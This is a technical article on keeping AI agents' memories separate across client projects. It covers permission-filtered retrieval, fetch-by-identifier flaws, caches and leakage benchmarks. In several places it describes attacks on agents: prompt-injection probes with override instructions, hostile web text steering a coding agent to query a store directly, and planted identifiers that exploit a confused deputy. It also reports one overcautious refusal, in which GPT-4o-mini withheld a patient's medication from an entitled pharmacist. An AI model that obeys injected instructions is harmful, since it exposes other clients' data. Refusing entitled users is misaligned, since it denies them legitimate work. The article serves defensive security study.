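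| GitHub Copilot | Repository for facts, user for preferences | Everyone with Copilot Memory access in the repository can use its facts | Nobody for facts; preferences follow their user | GitHub |
| Amazon AgentCore Memory | Namespace, actor or session | The developer chooses | Any caller whose permissions cover another namespace | The application, or AWS if the firm adds access policies |
| Google Memory Bank | Set of scope labels | The session's user ID | Any caller with access to the Google Cloud project, by requesting another scope | The application supplies the scope; Google can restrict it if the firm adds conditions |

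On most ChatGPT plans, including Business, two private projects with default memory can draw on each other's conversations. Setting either one to project-only memory separates them in both directions, though the change may take a few hours. Enterprise and Edu plans keep conversations within their project by default, but the user's saved memories remain available there. OpenAI has no setting that applies project-only memory to every project, so a firm on the Business plan depends on each employee to turn it on. The ChatGPT Work feature is unavailable in projects with project-only memory.

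Once a ChatGPT project is shared, it uses project-only memory, even if the owner later removes all the other members. This prevents a member's personal memories from reaching other members. It doesn't limit who can join, and on personal plans an owner can open a project to any signed-in user with the link. Members also can't view a list of the project's memories, which makes a leak or a planted memory harder to find.

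Claude never gives one project direct access to another's memory, but a detail from Birch could reach Alder in two steps. A chat outside any project can use Birch's memory, and if it repeated a detail that Claude then saved, Alder could use that saved memory. Anthropic doesn't describe this happening, but the default settings appear to permit it. Turning off "Use account memory" keeps a project fully separate. The older version of Claude's memory, which a small number of organisations still use, kept each project separate from the start, so the newer default is more convenient but isolates projects less.

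Copilot has the firmest project boundary of the three because it follows permissions that a software team already maintains. It creates repository facts only from the activity of people with write access, and can use them only in that repository. Its weak point is preferences, which follow a developer from one repository to another. The evidence saved with them may include the developer's own words, so a remark such as "at Birch we always use this registry" might become a preference and appear in Alder's work.

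According to GitHub's *Copilot Memory supports user preferences for Business, Enterprise* (2026), Copilot Memory confines stored information to the billing entity, the organisation or enterprise that pays for the licence. This protects one employer from another, but it does not separate Alder from Birch if the same firm pays for the work on both. As safeguards, code review ignores preferences, and administrators have to enable the feature on business plans. The request for permission to save a memory now states whether the memory belongs to the user or the repository (GitHub, 2026).

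Google's default is riskier for this firm. According to the July 2025 version of Google Cloud's *Generate memories*, the service takes the scope from the session's user ID unless the application supplies a different one. A developer who worked on Alder and Birch would have one collection of memories for both, so the firm would have to add a project label itself. Permissions cover a whole Google Cloud project by default, according to Google Cloud's *Control access to Memory Bank with IAM Conditions*. A firm can attach conditions that limit an account to certain scopes, but a backend account that serves both Alder and Birch needs access to both, so the application has to keep their memories separate.

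Amazon's gateway can check the end user's token, which avoids this problem for the operations it covers. The check doesn't cover batch operations, but a firm can block those entirely through its ordinary AWS account permissions. Blocking them for every agent is probably the right choice if the gateway has to keep clients apart.

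## Filtering every search by permission

Once the gateway knows the caller and the records carry labels, every search has to use both. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, define the results that a secure search may return:

{ d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit }

D is the shared store, and d is one document in it, or one record in an agent's memory. q is the query, and u is the user. The relevance function scores each document against the query, and θ is the score it must exceed. P is the access policy, which takes a user and a document and returns permit or deny. A document must pass both tests.

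The relevance function, like the cosine formula, doesn't take the user into account, so it can't replace the permission test. Raising the cutoff θ doesn't help either. When Alder's build fails in the same way as Birch's, the Birch log has one of the highest scores in the store, so a higher θ would remove many harmless records before it removed that one. Arceo and Narsing of Red Hat point out that keyword search has the same gap.

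Some designs try to build permission into the score. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* analyses a version in which a trusted server extends each record's embedding with a block of numbers that represents its policy, and extends each query with the block for the caller's policy. Suppose the original embeddings have length 1, the blocks have length M, and blocks for different policies are at right angles. The similarity scores then become:

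same policy: (q · m + M²) / (1 + M²)

different policies: at most 1 / (1 + M²)

Since q · m can't be lower than −1, every permitted record outranks every forbidden one when M² is greater than 2. With M² = 3, for example, permitted records score at least 0.5 and forbidden ones at most 0.25. Published systems of this general kind kept policies separate in the paper's tests. But ranking permitted records first doesn't exclude the forbidden ones. If Alder had only three records and the search always returned five, the last two would come from Birch unless the system also applied a cutoff. The researchers also found that a user who obtained a few hundred matching pairs of original and transformed embeddings under one policy could recover other original embeddings under it and, with more effort, forge queries for it. Even in these designs, the server's choice of block determines permission, so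 something still has to evaluate P.

### Three layers around a shared model

Arceo and Narsing built their design into OGX, an open-source server for AI agents formerly called Llama Stack. They tested it on company documents, but a search over an agent's memories has the same structure.

The first layer labels each document with its owner when the document enters the store, and every chunk of the document inherits the label. A gateway would label the Birch fix as Birch's when saving it, so no search could find it unlabelled.

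The second layer, the gate, checks permission twice. Before the search, the server checks whether the caller may use the collection at all, and a refused request never reaches the model. The server then filters individual chunks by their labels, inside the database search if the database allows it and otherwise on the results.

The third layer is the language model, which all tenants share. It needs no access rules of its own because it receives only permitted text. Sharing it saves a lot of money, since a firm with 20 clients and three models can run three deployments instead of 60. Arceo and Narsing assume that the model may repeat anything in its prompt, so the permission checks have to finish before the server builds the prompt.

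OGX refuses access unless a rule allows it. Its default rule allows access for a user who owns the resource, or whose roles, teams, projects or namespaces match the resource's labels. This rule is too broad for the example firm, because a developer who owned Birch's collection could search it during an Alder session. The firm's policy would also have to check the session's project.

### What the gate changed in tests

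Arceo and Narsing tested OGX with three invented tenants (finance, engineering and legal) with 100 documents each and some shared topics. They compared four configurations, with the gate on or off and the agent's loop of model and tool calls running on the client or the server. They sent each configuration 300 cross-tenant probes, such as a finance user's query for engineering documents. They also sent each one 90 injection probes, which included false claims about the user's role and instructions to override the rules.

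| Agent loop | Gate | Cross-tenant probes that leaked | Injection probes that leaked | Mean response time | Queries per second, 25 at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client | Off | 98–100% | 80% (72 of 90) | 4.2 s | 5.4 |
| Client | On | 0% | 0% | 3.9 s | 4.2 |
| Server | Off | 98–100% | 62% (56 of 90) | 7.6 s | 2.2 |
| Server | On | 0% | 0% | 6.9 s | 2.6 |

The near-total leakage without the gate is due in large part to the choice of queries. If a finance user asks for engineering documents and nothing checks permission, the closest matches will be engineering documents. In a separate test with artificial embeddings, which made different tenants' documents about 0.95 similar, 52% of ungated queries leaked. Neither figure estimates how often ordinary work would cause a leak.

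The zeros are more useful, though unlike an attack success rate, they don't measure a probability. A rule that compares labels gives the same answer every time, so the test mainly confirms that OGX applied the rule on the paths tested. The test used GPT-4o-mini, which is far behind today's best models, but this hardly matters because the gate acts before the model receives any documents.

Without the gate, the injection probes leaked less often than the plain questions. Arceo and Narsing attribute the probes' leaks to ordinary relevance search, so an attacker would have gained nothing by adding hostile instructions to a plain question. With the gate on, the instructions had no effect because P takes the user and the document as inputs but not the query. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) makes it an explicit design rule that the gate in the retrieval path never reads the text of the request.

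Filters that interpret language lose this advantage. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 118 papers on defences for systems that retrieve documents for a language model. One AI-driven filter, which inferred what each user's role allowed, scored 0.89 on F1, a combined measure of missed and mistaken decisions where 1 is perfect. A simple fixed filter scored 0.93 to 0.94. Another filter, for confidentiality, caught only about 74% of what it should have when users left the project's name out of their questions.

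The gate can also improve results for legitimate users, because forbidden records no longer take up places in the results. In the test with artificial embeddings, the share of the top five results that were relevant rose from 0.200 to 0.433. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026) found a similar benefit in agent memory, using 10,000 synthetic histories of conversations among several people. Each memory carried a list of who was present when the agent recorded it, and the system admitted the memory to a later prompt only if everyone now present was on the list. No forbidden memory appeared in any of 200,000 prompts, whereas an unfiltered search put one in 82% of its prompts. The filtered search's Recall@5, the share of the relevant records that appear in the first five results, was also 0.30 higher.

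In OGX, the gate added about 19 milliseconds to a search. Authentication took roughly 14 of these, looking up the tenant's store about 5, and evaluating the policy less than 1. A model call through OpenAI's service took 3 to 7 seconds, and its response times varied by far more than the delay from the gate, so gated runs could finish sooner than ungated ones. The authentication server was a simple stand-in, and a firm's real identity provider might be slower. The throughput figures are also noisy, since turning the gate on lowered throughput on the client and raised it on the server.

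Arceo and Narsing tested software they had helped to build, which is normal in the field. Liu and colleagues had some concern about the independence of the evaluation in 109 of the 118 papers they assessed, mostly because researchers had tested their own defences, and 108 papers reported an improvement. Self-testing is less of a worry for a rule this simple than for a learned filter, but an outsider might have tried more ways to get around the rule.

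### Why the check belongs on the server

Client-side gating stopped every probe, just as server-side gating did, but it gives a weaker guarantee. The client is the program that runs the agent's loop, perhaps on a developer's laptop. If compromised, it could call an ungated search, and leakage would return to 100%. The experiment couldn't detect this difference because its client always called the gated search.

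A coding agent makes the problem more pressing, because it may be able to read a store password kept on the laptop. An instruction in a web page might then lead the agent to query the store directly, without anyone breaking into the client first.

Ordinary bugs are another reason to take the check out of the client's code. Budigi and Sirigiri (2026), in *Beyond Similarity Search*, simulated errors in an application's filter and found leaks in two of 1,000 queries. When the database applied the filter itself, there were none. The leak rate depends on which bugs they chose to simulate, so it can't be applied to a real application. The comparison does illustrate that when the database always applies the filter, a developer can't leave it out by mistake somewhere in the code.

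Arceo and Narsing solve this by running the whole agent loop on the server, where the client controls what to ask but not how the search runs. This added about 3 seconds to each response, far more than 19 milliseconds, and roughly halved throughput under heavy load. The tests measured the time to a complete answer, so users would notice less delay if the answer appeared as the model wrote it. Arceo and Narsing expect many firms to run permission checks on the server and other parts of the agent on the client.

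For a memory gateway, this mixture is probably enough. The agent could keep running on the developer's laptop, while only the gateway would hold the store's password, and it would offer no search that skips the permission check. A compromised client could send any query, but the gateway would still check permission. The extra time should be close to the 19 milliseconds, because only the memory search moves to the server. One gap would remain, since a client that worked on Birch in the morning might still have Birch's text in its conversation history when it switched to Alder.

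### Filtering before or after the search

A gateway can filter the results once the search has finished, or it can have the database apply the filter during the search, which is called predicate pushdown. Under Arceo and Narsing's condition, the order makes no difference, because a document either passes both tests or doesn't. But most memory systems return the k best matches instead of everything above a cutoff, and then the order matters:

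after-filtering: take the top k of all records, then keep the permitted ones

pushdown: take the top k of the permitted records

If the filter works, neither method returns a forbidden record, but after-filtering can miss permitted ones. Suppose the five closest matches to Alder's query are all chunks of the Birch log, and Alder's own note on the fault comes sixth. Pushdown returns the note. After-filtering removes all five chunks and returns nothing, so the agent carries on as if it had no memory of the fault, and nobody sees an error.

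The usual remedy is to fetch more candidates than needed. If Alder owns 1% of the store and ownership is unrelated to similarity, one candidate in 100 will be permitted on average, so five permitted records require:

5 / 0.01 = 500 candidates

This is an average, so with 500 candidates about 44% of searches would still find fewer than five permitted records. The system would need roughly 900 candidates to find five in 95% of searches. The assumption about ownership can also be wrong in either direction. Alder's questions usually resemble Alder's own records, which reduces the number needed, but the number could be much higher when Birch has hundreds of log chunks about the same fault.

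The index increases the computation this requires. Many vector databases use HNSW, an index that links each embedding to some of its neighbours so that a search can move from one to the next towards the query. To find five records reliably, the search has to keep a list of more than five candidates. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, put the usual length at five to ten times the number of results, or 25 to 50 candidates for five records. Their cost model multiplies this by an "inflation factor", the number of records in the index divided by the number the caller may see. For Alder the factor is 100, so the list grows to between 2,500 and 5,000 candidates. If the list grows larger than the index, the search has to examine every record.

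Arceo and Narsing measured the loss with sqlite-vec, a small vector database without pushdown. They fetched five times as many candidates as they needed:

| Chunks in the store | Recall@5 with after-filtering |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.000 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 |
| 50,000 | 0.002 |

Nothing leaked at any store size, but at 50,000 chunks the search was useless. Recall fell in exact proportion as the store grew. This pattern would appear if the caller had about 20 chunks and only other tenants' data grew. At 50,000 chunks, a search with 25 candidates would then find an average of 0.01 permitted chunks when it needed five, a recall of 0.002. The decline is probably this regular partly because the data is synthetic, and a real store would lose recall less evenly. Arceo and Narsing also state that databases with pushdown keep Recall@5 at 1.000 at every size, but they report measurements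 only for sqlite-vec.

After-filtering doesn't always lose much recall. In Liu's memory tests, taking the top 20 candidates and then dropping the forbidden ones lost none, because at most eight memories about other people could take up places in the top 20. After-filtering may be the better choice when a caller is allowed to see most of the store. Han and colleagues found it more efficient in that case, and *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Vector Databases* (2026) found that one database's after-filtering was as fast as another's filtering during the search, or slightly faster. An agent confined to one of many projects, however, is allowed to see only a small part of the store.

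Security is another reason to filter early. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates after-filtering "insufficient alone", because the store has already returned forbidden text and only one filter keeps it from the model. Liu and colleagues cite a test in which searching first and filtering afterwards exposed unauthorized text in 86.1% of queries. This seems to contradict the zero leakage in OGX, but the test probably counted what the search fetched before the filter ran, whereas Arceo and Narsing counted what passed the filter. Both counts would matter to a firm that logs or caches its raw search results.

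A filter that removes every forbidden record may still leak information about those records. Espiritu and Cash (2026) showed in *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* that databases which filter after running a query can disclose hidden data through response times and ranking statistics. OGX's threat model excludes such leaks.

### When pushdown still filters late

Arceo and Narsing recommend databases that support pushdown and name Qdrant, Milvus and pgvector, an extension that adds vector search to PostgreSQL. But according to pgvector's documentation, with an approximate index such as HNSW, PostgreSQL applies the filter after it scans the index, even when the filter is part of the query. By default, the scan produces 40 candidates. If a filter matches 10% of the records, about four candidates remain. For Alder, where the filter matches 1%, the average would be 0.4.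 The application never receives a forbidden record, but recall drops much as it does with after-filtering.

Since version 0.8.0, a firm can turn on iterative scans, which continue through the index until they find enough permitted records or reach a default limit of about 20,000 records scanned. If 1% of records were permitted, that limit would allow around 200 of them, which is plenty. If Alder owned only one record in 10,000, the scan would find about two before it stopped.

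A simpler solution is to skip the approximate index. The database can use an ordinary index on the project label to find all of Alder's records, then compare the query with each one. This search is exact, so it can't miss a close match, and pgvector's documentation recommends it when a filter matches a small percentage of records. A project is likely to have a few thousand curated memories at most, so the comparison should be fast. Very large projects could have their own approximate indexes. Han and colleagues extend this idea to records that several roles share. They group records by the exact set of roles that may read them, and copy or merge groups within a storage limit.

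Budigi and Sirigiri report that filtering by tenant and category inside PostgreSQL cut the typical search time from 1.77 to 0.46 milliseconds, but some of the fast searches may have returned fewer results than requested. They used pgvector 0.6.0, which predates iterative scans, and their 20 tenants and five categories would leave about 1% of records matching. They don't report recall. A firm that tests its own gateway should measure recall for its smallest project as well as leakage, because a search that returns nothing would pass a leakage test.

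The two kinds of filter work well together because pushdown keeps recall high and a second check on the results can catch mistakes in the first filter. OGX always filters the results, even when the database has already done so, and this took between 0.7 and 3 milliseconds in the tests. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also combines the two methods in its worked example, an insurance firm whose officers may see only the claims assigned to them.

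### What the filter depends on

Arceo and Narsing's guarantee holds only if the authentication service matches each token to the right tenant. If the service assigns Birch's identity to an Alder session, the gate will return Birch's records to that session even though it applies the policy correctly.

The labels must also be correct. Liu and colleagues cite a system that became vulnerable when 5% to 10% of its documents had randomly corrupted labels. A Birch record with Alder's label passes every check, including the second filter, which reads the same label. OGX's design reduces this risk by making ownership permanent once a document enters the store. A memory gateway that lets people share records would therefore need a separate field for permitted projects, so that Alder could get access to the Birch fix without a change of ownership.

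The database must also apply the filter it receives. If it ignored a misspelled field name, for example, the search would cover the whole store. The second check does help here, provided the gateway runs it in its own code. None of this covers requests that fetch a record by its identifier, because they don't involve a search.

Even with all of these in place, the filter can't block a poisoned record inside the permitted scope, such as a false claim about the package server in Birch's own memory. A Birch agent's search would return that record because it is relevant and permitted.

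The filter also has no effect on what the model learned in training, so the model may produce a detail from its training data whatever the search returns. The risk would be greater if the firm fine-tuned one shared model on session logs from both clients. Arceo and Narsing note that a separate model for each tenant would prevent this but consider it too expensive at scale. The firm can avoid that added risk more cheaply by keeping clients' logs out of the training data for any shared model.

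## Read paths that escape the search filter

A filter on searches does not protect memories that are exposed in other ways. An agent can fetch a record by its identifier, follow a link from another record, or read a summary that draws on several records. Caches, exports, review screens and error messages can also reveal what the store contains.

*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* states a rule broad enough to cover them all, called Inv-Scope:

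m ∈ r ⟹ auth(a, s, G)

Here r is the set of records that the system returns to agent a, m is any record in r, s is the scope of m, and G is the system's access rules. The function auth is true if the rules entitle the agent to a record with that scope. The formula means that no agent may receive a record that it isn't entitled to see. It contains no query or similarity score, so it applies however the agent requests records. It also requires the system to check every level of the scope. A check on the tenant alone would let Alder's agent read Birch's records, because both belong to the same tenant.

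### MemClaw's fetch by identifier

The paper tests this rule on MemClaw, a commercial memory service made by Caura.ai. Some of the researchers work for Caura.ai, and the others are at Ben-Gurion University. They ran the tests on the live service on 30 May 2026, inside one tenant with four groups of six agents. In the example firm, Alder and Birch would each be one of these groups.

One agent in each group saved two secrets, one for its group and one for itself alone. Each secret had its own wording and a unique marker string, called a canary, which showed whether a response contained it. All 24 agents then tried to read all eight secrets, which makes 192 probes:

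| Secret | Agent asking | Probes | Should it succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group | Same group | 24 | Yes |
| Private | Its owner | 4 | Yes |
| Group | Another group | 72 | No |
| Private | Another group | 72 | No |
| Private | Same group, but not the owner | 20 | No |

The researchers first fetched the secrets by identifier, using a key that belonged to the whole tenant. All 164 forbidden fetches returned the record. This shows what a firm would risk by giving its agents such a key, but it isn't in itself a violation of Inv-Scope. Although the test treated each fetch as coming from a particular agent, MemClaw received only the tenant's key, which was valid for everything in the tenant and didn't identify an agent.

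They then used keys issued to individual agents. MemClaw gives each agent a trust level and requires level 2 to read another group's records, but an agent at level 1 fetched one. The gateway had identified the agent correctly and passed its identity along, but the code that handled the fetch checked only that the record and the caller belonged to the same tenant.

The paper classes this as a confused deputy, a program that uses its own wide permissions on behalf of a caller who lacks them. *Position* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) also applies the term to agents, because an agent that obeys a web page uses its authority for a source that has none. The two faults can combine. A hostile comment could give Alder's agent the identifier of a Birch record, and a fetch handler like MemClaw's would return the record.

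Long random identifiers are hard to guess, but systems rarely treat them as secrets. They appear in logs and in the fields that show where a memory came from. A memory in MemClaw can include the identifier of the memory it was derived from, and the researchers traced these chains by fetching each identifier in turn. If the firm shared the Birch fix with Alder, the shared copy might contain the identifier of the original memory, and that memory has all of Birch's details.

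Caura.ai corrected the handler the next day, and the researchers ran 96 more fetches with agents' own keys. Agents at level 1 succeeded in none of 36 attempts to read other groups' records, and agents at level 2 succeeded in all 36 of theirs, so the handler wasn't refusing every request. The evidence for the original fault is weaker, because it consists of a small test and a reading of the code, and nobody can now reproduce the fault on the live service. The researchers used only one tenant, so they didn't measure isolation between tenants.

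### Conflicting results from MemClaw's search

The same 192 probes also tested search. Each query used a secret's own wording, and the request named the searching agent's group as a filter. The search returned the secret in 72 of the 164 forbidden cases (43.9%) and missed it in 4 of the 28 permitted ones.

In a separate test of how memories spread, one agent wrote 40 facts for its group, and two agents outside the group searched for each fact. This time, none of the 80 searches returned any of the facts. Three agents inside the group found them in 117 of 120 attempts, so the facts were searchable.

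The paper attributes the 72 leaks to the fact that the group filter "coexists with embedding-similarity ranking". This doesn't explain much, since ranking should only order the records that pass the filter. The paper doesn't break down the 72 leaks or reconcile them with the 0 out of 80 in the second test. Chance probably doesn't explain the difference, because the 95% confidence interval for the second test reaches only 4.6%.

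The search may have ignored the group filter and hidden every private secret, even from its owner, because the tenant-wide key didn't identify an agent. This is a guess based on the probe counts. Other groups' agents made exactly 72 probes for group secrets, and owners made exactly four for their own private secrets. But the second test also used facts saved for a group, and this fault should have exposed those too. The two tests may have called the search in different ways.

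The conflict matters more after the repair because, according to the paper, the corrected fetch applies the same filter that search already had, and the follow-up test covered only fetches. The search leak may therefore remain. A firm considering MemClaw should repeat the search test with keys for individual agents.

### Review screens, exports and error messages

People read memories too, not just agents. A review screen shows candidate memories before anyone has approved their content or scope, so it may contain secrets that would never reach the searchable store. If an Alder reviewer can open the whole firm's queue, Birch's content leaks to that reviewer before it becomes a memory.

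*memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes an open-source format for memory operations that includes a review screen. Someone working with one agent's memories might guess the identifier of another agent's record and try to approve or delete it. To prevent this, memorywire changes a record only if the request matches the record's identifier and agent, and the record is still marked as awaiting a decision. The reviewer gets the same message whichever condition fails.

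This guard leaves a substantial risk because all reviewers share one access token, so the server can't distinguish an Alder reviewer from a Birch reviewer. It can check that a record belongs to the agent named in the request, but not that the reviewer is allowed to act for that agent. If the firm doesn't set a token, the screen requires no login. Munirathinam plans to add separate permissions for each reviewer.

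Exports have a similar weakness. A backup job usually needs an account that can read the whole store. If a developer on Alder could use that job to export "build lessons", the file might include Birch's lessons. The gateway should apply the developer's scope to the export. The firm must then protect the file, because the gateway no longer controls who opens it.

Error messages can reveal that a record exists without showing its text. MemClaw now answers a forbidden fetch with a 404, the standard reply for something that doesn't exist, because "Access denied" would confirm that the identifier was real. Refused writes can reveal as much. MemClaw rejects a write that nearly duplicates an existing memory. If a service made that comparison across projects, Alder's agent could save guesses about Birch and learn from the refusals which ones were close.

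### Links and summaries

Some systems store links between records, usually ones that mention the same people, products or servers. They find a few records by similarity and then follow the links to related ones. *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG* (Thornton, 2026) shows that following the links can leak another tenant's data even when the similarity search alone would not.

Suppose Alder's and Birch's notes on the build failure both mention the same package registry. The search correctly returns only Alder's note. The system then follows a link from that note to the registry, and another from the registry to Birch's note. To prevent this, the gateway has to check permission for each record it reaches through a link.

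The links themselves may be confidential. *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Liu, Zhang and Wang) found that graph-based systems may leak less raw text than ordinary retrieval but are much more vulnerable to extraction of entities and their relationships. A link between Birch and the registry reveals to Alder which supplier Birch uses, even if Birch's note stays hidden. Links therefore need their own scope labels.

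Summaries are harder to control because the forbidden record never appears in the response. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the example of a research group whose agent learns from one user's crystallography experiments and saves the methods in a shared playbook. When a colleague asks what the group is doing, the agent draws on the playbook and reveals unpublished work. Similarly, a firm-wide monthly summary of build problems could reveal the names of Birch's servers to Alder.

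A safe default is to let a caller read a summary only if the caller may read everything that went into it:

readers(summary) = readers(source 1) ∩ readers(source 2) ∩ … ∩ readers(source n)

If a summary draws on one source that is only for Alder and another that is only for Birch, neither project's agents can read it. This is strict, but it prevents a background job from widening access by itself. The firm would usually do better to summarise each project separately and have a person decide which general lessons to release. The rule depends on a complete list of sources, but an agent that writes a summary at the end of a long session may include something it read hours earlier, with no identifier attached.

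### Caches

A semantic cache stores answers and reuses them when a new question is similar enough to an old one. If a Birch developer asks about the build failure and an Alder developer later asks the same thing, the cache could return Birch's answer without running a search, which means the search filter wouldn't run either.

*From Similarity to Vulnerability* (2026) proposes that each user or session should have a separate part of the cache:

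hit(k, u) ⟺ there is an entry i with u_i = u and sim(k, k_i) ≥ τ

Here k is the new question and u identifies the user or session. k_i and u_i are the corresponding values for a stored entry, and τ is the minimum similarity the system requires. For the example firm, u would also have to identify the project. Separating entries this way means fewer reused answers, more model calls and more duplicate entries. The gateway must also clear cached answers when permissions change, or Alder could keep using the Birch fix after losing access to it.

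The servers that run language models have a different cache. They save the computation for the beginning of a prompt and reuse it when another prompt begins with the same text, so the response starts sooner. By timing responses, an attacker can test a guess about what another user recently sent. The cache doesn't give one user another's text, so the attack works only on text the attacker can guess. A semantic cache is therefore probably the greater danger for most memories.

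*Where the Savings Go* (2026) notes that commercial model services separate these caches by organisation, workspace or account, so teams within one account may share a cache. *CacheProbe* (2026) examines the same problem at OpenRouter, which forwards requests from many users to model providers under shared credentials. The caches were isolated again when users supplied their own keys. A memory gateway that used one key to call a model for both Alder and Birch could have the same weakness, so each project should have its own account or workspace if the provider isolates caches at that level.

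Separate caches slow the model down somewhat. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) found that giving each user a separate cache increased the wait for the first word or word fragment by 2.3% to 8.9% with Llama-2-13B and by 8.3% to 38.9% with Llama-2-70B. These are old models, and separating projects should add less delay than separating every user, because colleagues on a project could still share a cache.

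Some model servers also save whole conversations so that a client can resume them. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) reports tests in which one client restored another's saved state in all 200 trials. The fault resembles MemClaw's, since the server authenticated each client correctly but didn't check whether the saved state belonged to the client requesting it.

### Leaving the decision to the model

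Some systems give the model everything relevant and instruct it to withhold whatever the requester isn't allowed to see. *GateMem* tests how well this works in 91 scenarios set in hospitals, offices, universities and households, where an average of 13 people share an assistant's memory. Over about 223 turns, they add facts, change permissions and ask the assistant to forget things.

At 2,218 hidden checkpoints, someone asks the assistant a question. The model receives the person's verified identity and role and the access policy, but it doesn't know what the checkpoint is testing. Of these checkpoints, 728 test whether it answers legitimate questions, 727 whether it protects confidential information and 763 whether it reveals something it should have forgotten. The overall score is:

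MGS = U × (1 − A) × (1 − F)

U is the share of legitimate questions that the assistant answers fully. A and F are the failure rates for access control and forgetting. Because the formula multiplies the terms, a system can't make up for serious leaks by being useful, or for refusing everything by being safe. GPT-5.4 obtained these scores in two of the four settings:

| Setting | What the model receives | U | A | F | MGS |
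|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Full history | 91.4% | 10.4% | 2.3% | 80.1% |
| Medical | Ordinary retrieval | 64.8% | 25.0% | 7.9% | 44.7% |
| Medical | Retrieval with policy data | 37.1% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 31.8% |
| Medical | Mem0's memories | 38.1% | 28.1% | 5.6% | 25.8% |
| Office | Full history | 89.6% | 33.9% | 4.5% | 56.5% |
| Office | Ordinary retrieval | 74.0% | 29.8% | 9.5% | 47.0% |
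| Office | Retrieval with policy data | 76.0% | 19.9% | 6.3% | 57.0% |
| Office | Mem0's memories | 40.3% | 16.4% | 14.4% | 28.8% |

The 80.1% was the benchmark's best score, but that system still revealed protected information at about one in ten access-control checkpoints. The lowest leak rate for any model and memory system was 5.6%, from DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the education setting, where it answered only 23.9% of legitimate questions. These are actual disclosures, because the reported A counts leaked content, not replies that merely had the wrong label. GPT-4o judged the replies, and human reviewers agreed with at least 97.7% of its labels in a sample from one run.

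Retrieval with policy data adds the requester's identity and the access rules to the search. The paper calls this filtering, but the prompt still includes a warning that retrieved text may contain protected information, and the model makes the final decision. In the medical setting, this method cut GPT-5.4's leaks by more than half, but the model also answered a much smaller share of legitimate questions. In one case, GPT-4o-mini refused to show a patient's current medication to a pharmacist who was entitled to see it.

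A partial answer can also reveal too much. When a patient's relative asked whether a chart concerned dermatology or a sexually transmitted infection, the memory system A-Mem labelled its reply as redacted but confirmed that the chart concerned the infection.

Models newer than GPT-5.4 may leak less. With ordinary retrieval in the medical setting, the leak rate was 58.9% for GPT-4o-mini and 12.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. This variation is a reason to filter text before it reaches the prompt, because a firm shouldn't have to reassess Birch's confidentiality each time it changes models. In Arceo and Narsing's tests, a permission check before the prompt stopped every leak even with GPT-4o-mini, though the questions were simpler than GateMem's.

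A filter can't make all of GateMem's decisions. A relative may be allowed to know the time of an appointment but not a test result, and if one record contains both, the filter must release or withhold both. Splitting such records when the agent saves them would help. The gateway can then strictly enforce the boundary between Alder and Birch, while the model makes finer judgements about text that the project is already allowed to use.

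### Testing every path

The researchers who tested MemClaw have released their test software, ArgusFleet, and its canaries suit other gateways too. A tester can plant different canaries in Alder's and Birch's memories, then call every operation with the kind of key that agents normally use. The table lists tests to run from Alder:

| Read path | Test from Alder | Sign of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch | Request a Birch record by its real identifier | The response contains Birch's canary |
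| Links | Search for an Alder record that shares a link with a Birch record | The response contains Birch's canary or a link to Birch |
| Summary | Request a summary after background jobs have run | It contains a Birch fact, even in other words |
| Cache | Repeat a question that Birch has just asked | The answer contains Birch's information |
| Export or review screen | Open it with an Alder account | It contains Birch's canary |
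| Error message | Request a real Birch identifier, then an invented one | The replies differ |

Each test needs a permitted version that should succeed, as in MemClaw's second round. The summary test also needs a distinctive invented fact, such as the name of a server that doesn't exist, because a model may drop a random string but keep the meaning. An invented fact is easier to recognise after rewording.

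*Who Remembers What?* (2026) uses a similar method to find where a leak begins. It hides private facts in ordinary-looking files, such as a half-completed loan application called form.txt, and records whether the agent opens them. It then looks for each fact in the session log passed to the memory writer, the user's own store, and other users' stores. If the firm found the invented Birch server in Alder's store, it could correct the process that put it there without waiting for an agent to retrieve it.

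Like tests for poisoning, these tests have to run across several sessions. Siu and colleagues describe a legal assistant that helps one attorney on Monday with a brief involving a sealed witness identity, then reveals the identity on Friday to an attorney on another case. The firm should also rerun the tests whenever the gateway gains a new operation. If the test program gets its list of operations from the gateway, it can report any that don't have a test yet.

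## Why raw traces are kept out of retrieval

A permission check only tests whether a caller may read a record, so even if scope kept Alder out of the Birch log, a search by Birch's own agents could still return anything in it, useful or not. A gateway can prevent this by admitting only curated records, not raw traces, to the searchable store.

### What the Birch trace would bring back

| Content | In the Birch trace | What could happen if a search returned it |
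|---|---|---|
| Secrets | The access key that a command printed | The agent copies the key into a file or a message |
| Failed attempts | The two fixes that didn't work | The agent tries them again |
| Boilerplate | Download progress, standard warnings, a line saying that tests passed | It fills places in the results, or looks like proof that a fix worked |
| Facts true of one version | A fix that depends on the installed version of the package manager | The agent applies it after an upgrade and breaks the build |
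| Outsiders' text | The instruction to install packages from an unknown server | The agent obeys it |

Cutting the log into chunks makes the failed attempts more misleading. A command can fall in one chunk and the error it caused in the next, so a search may return a failed fix without the evidence that it failed.

Facts tied to a version go out of date quickly in coding work. *MemTrace* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) recorded coding agents' completed steps on long tasks, along with the files each step depended on. For 57% of 9,226 such records, at least one of those files changed later in the same task. The estimated chance that a record's files were unchanged fell to about half after 1,000 logged events. A changed file doesn't prove that the record is wrong, but someone has to check. The Birch trace could be months old when a search returns it.

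Software can remove some of this material with simple rules, such as a pattern match that finds access keys in a standard format. Failed or outdated fixes are harder to recognise because their text looks the same as that of a working fix.

### Why repetition is not evidence

*When Not to Write Memory* (Qi, Xu and Li, 2026) argues against saving a claim just because several agents report it, on the ground that "repetition is not evidence". If five agents make the same claim, they may have discovered it separately, or they may all have read the same outdated note, had the same prompt, or relied on the same faulty tool.

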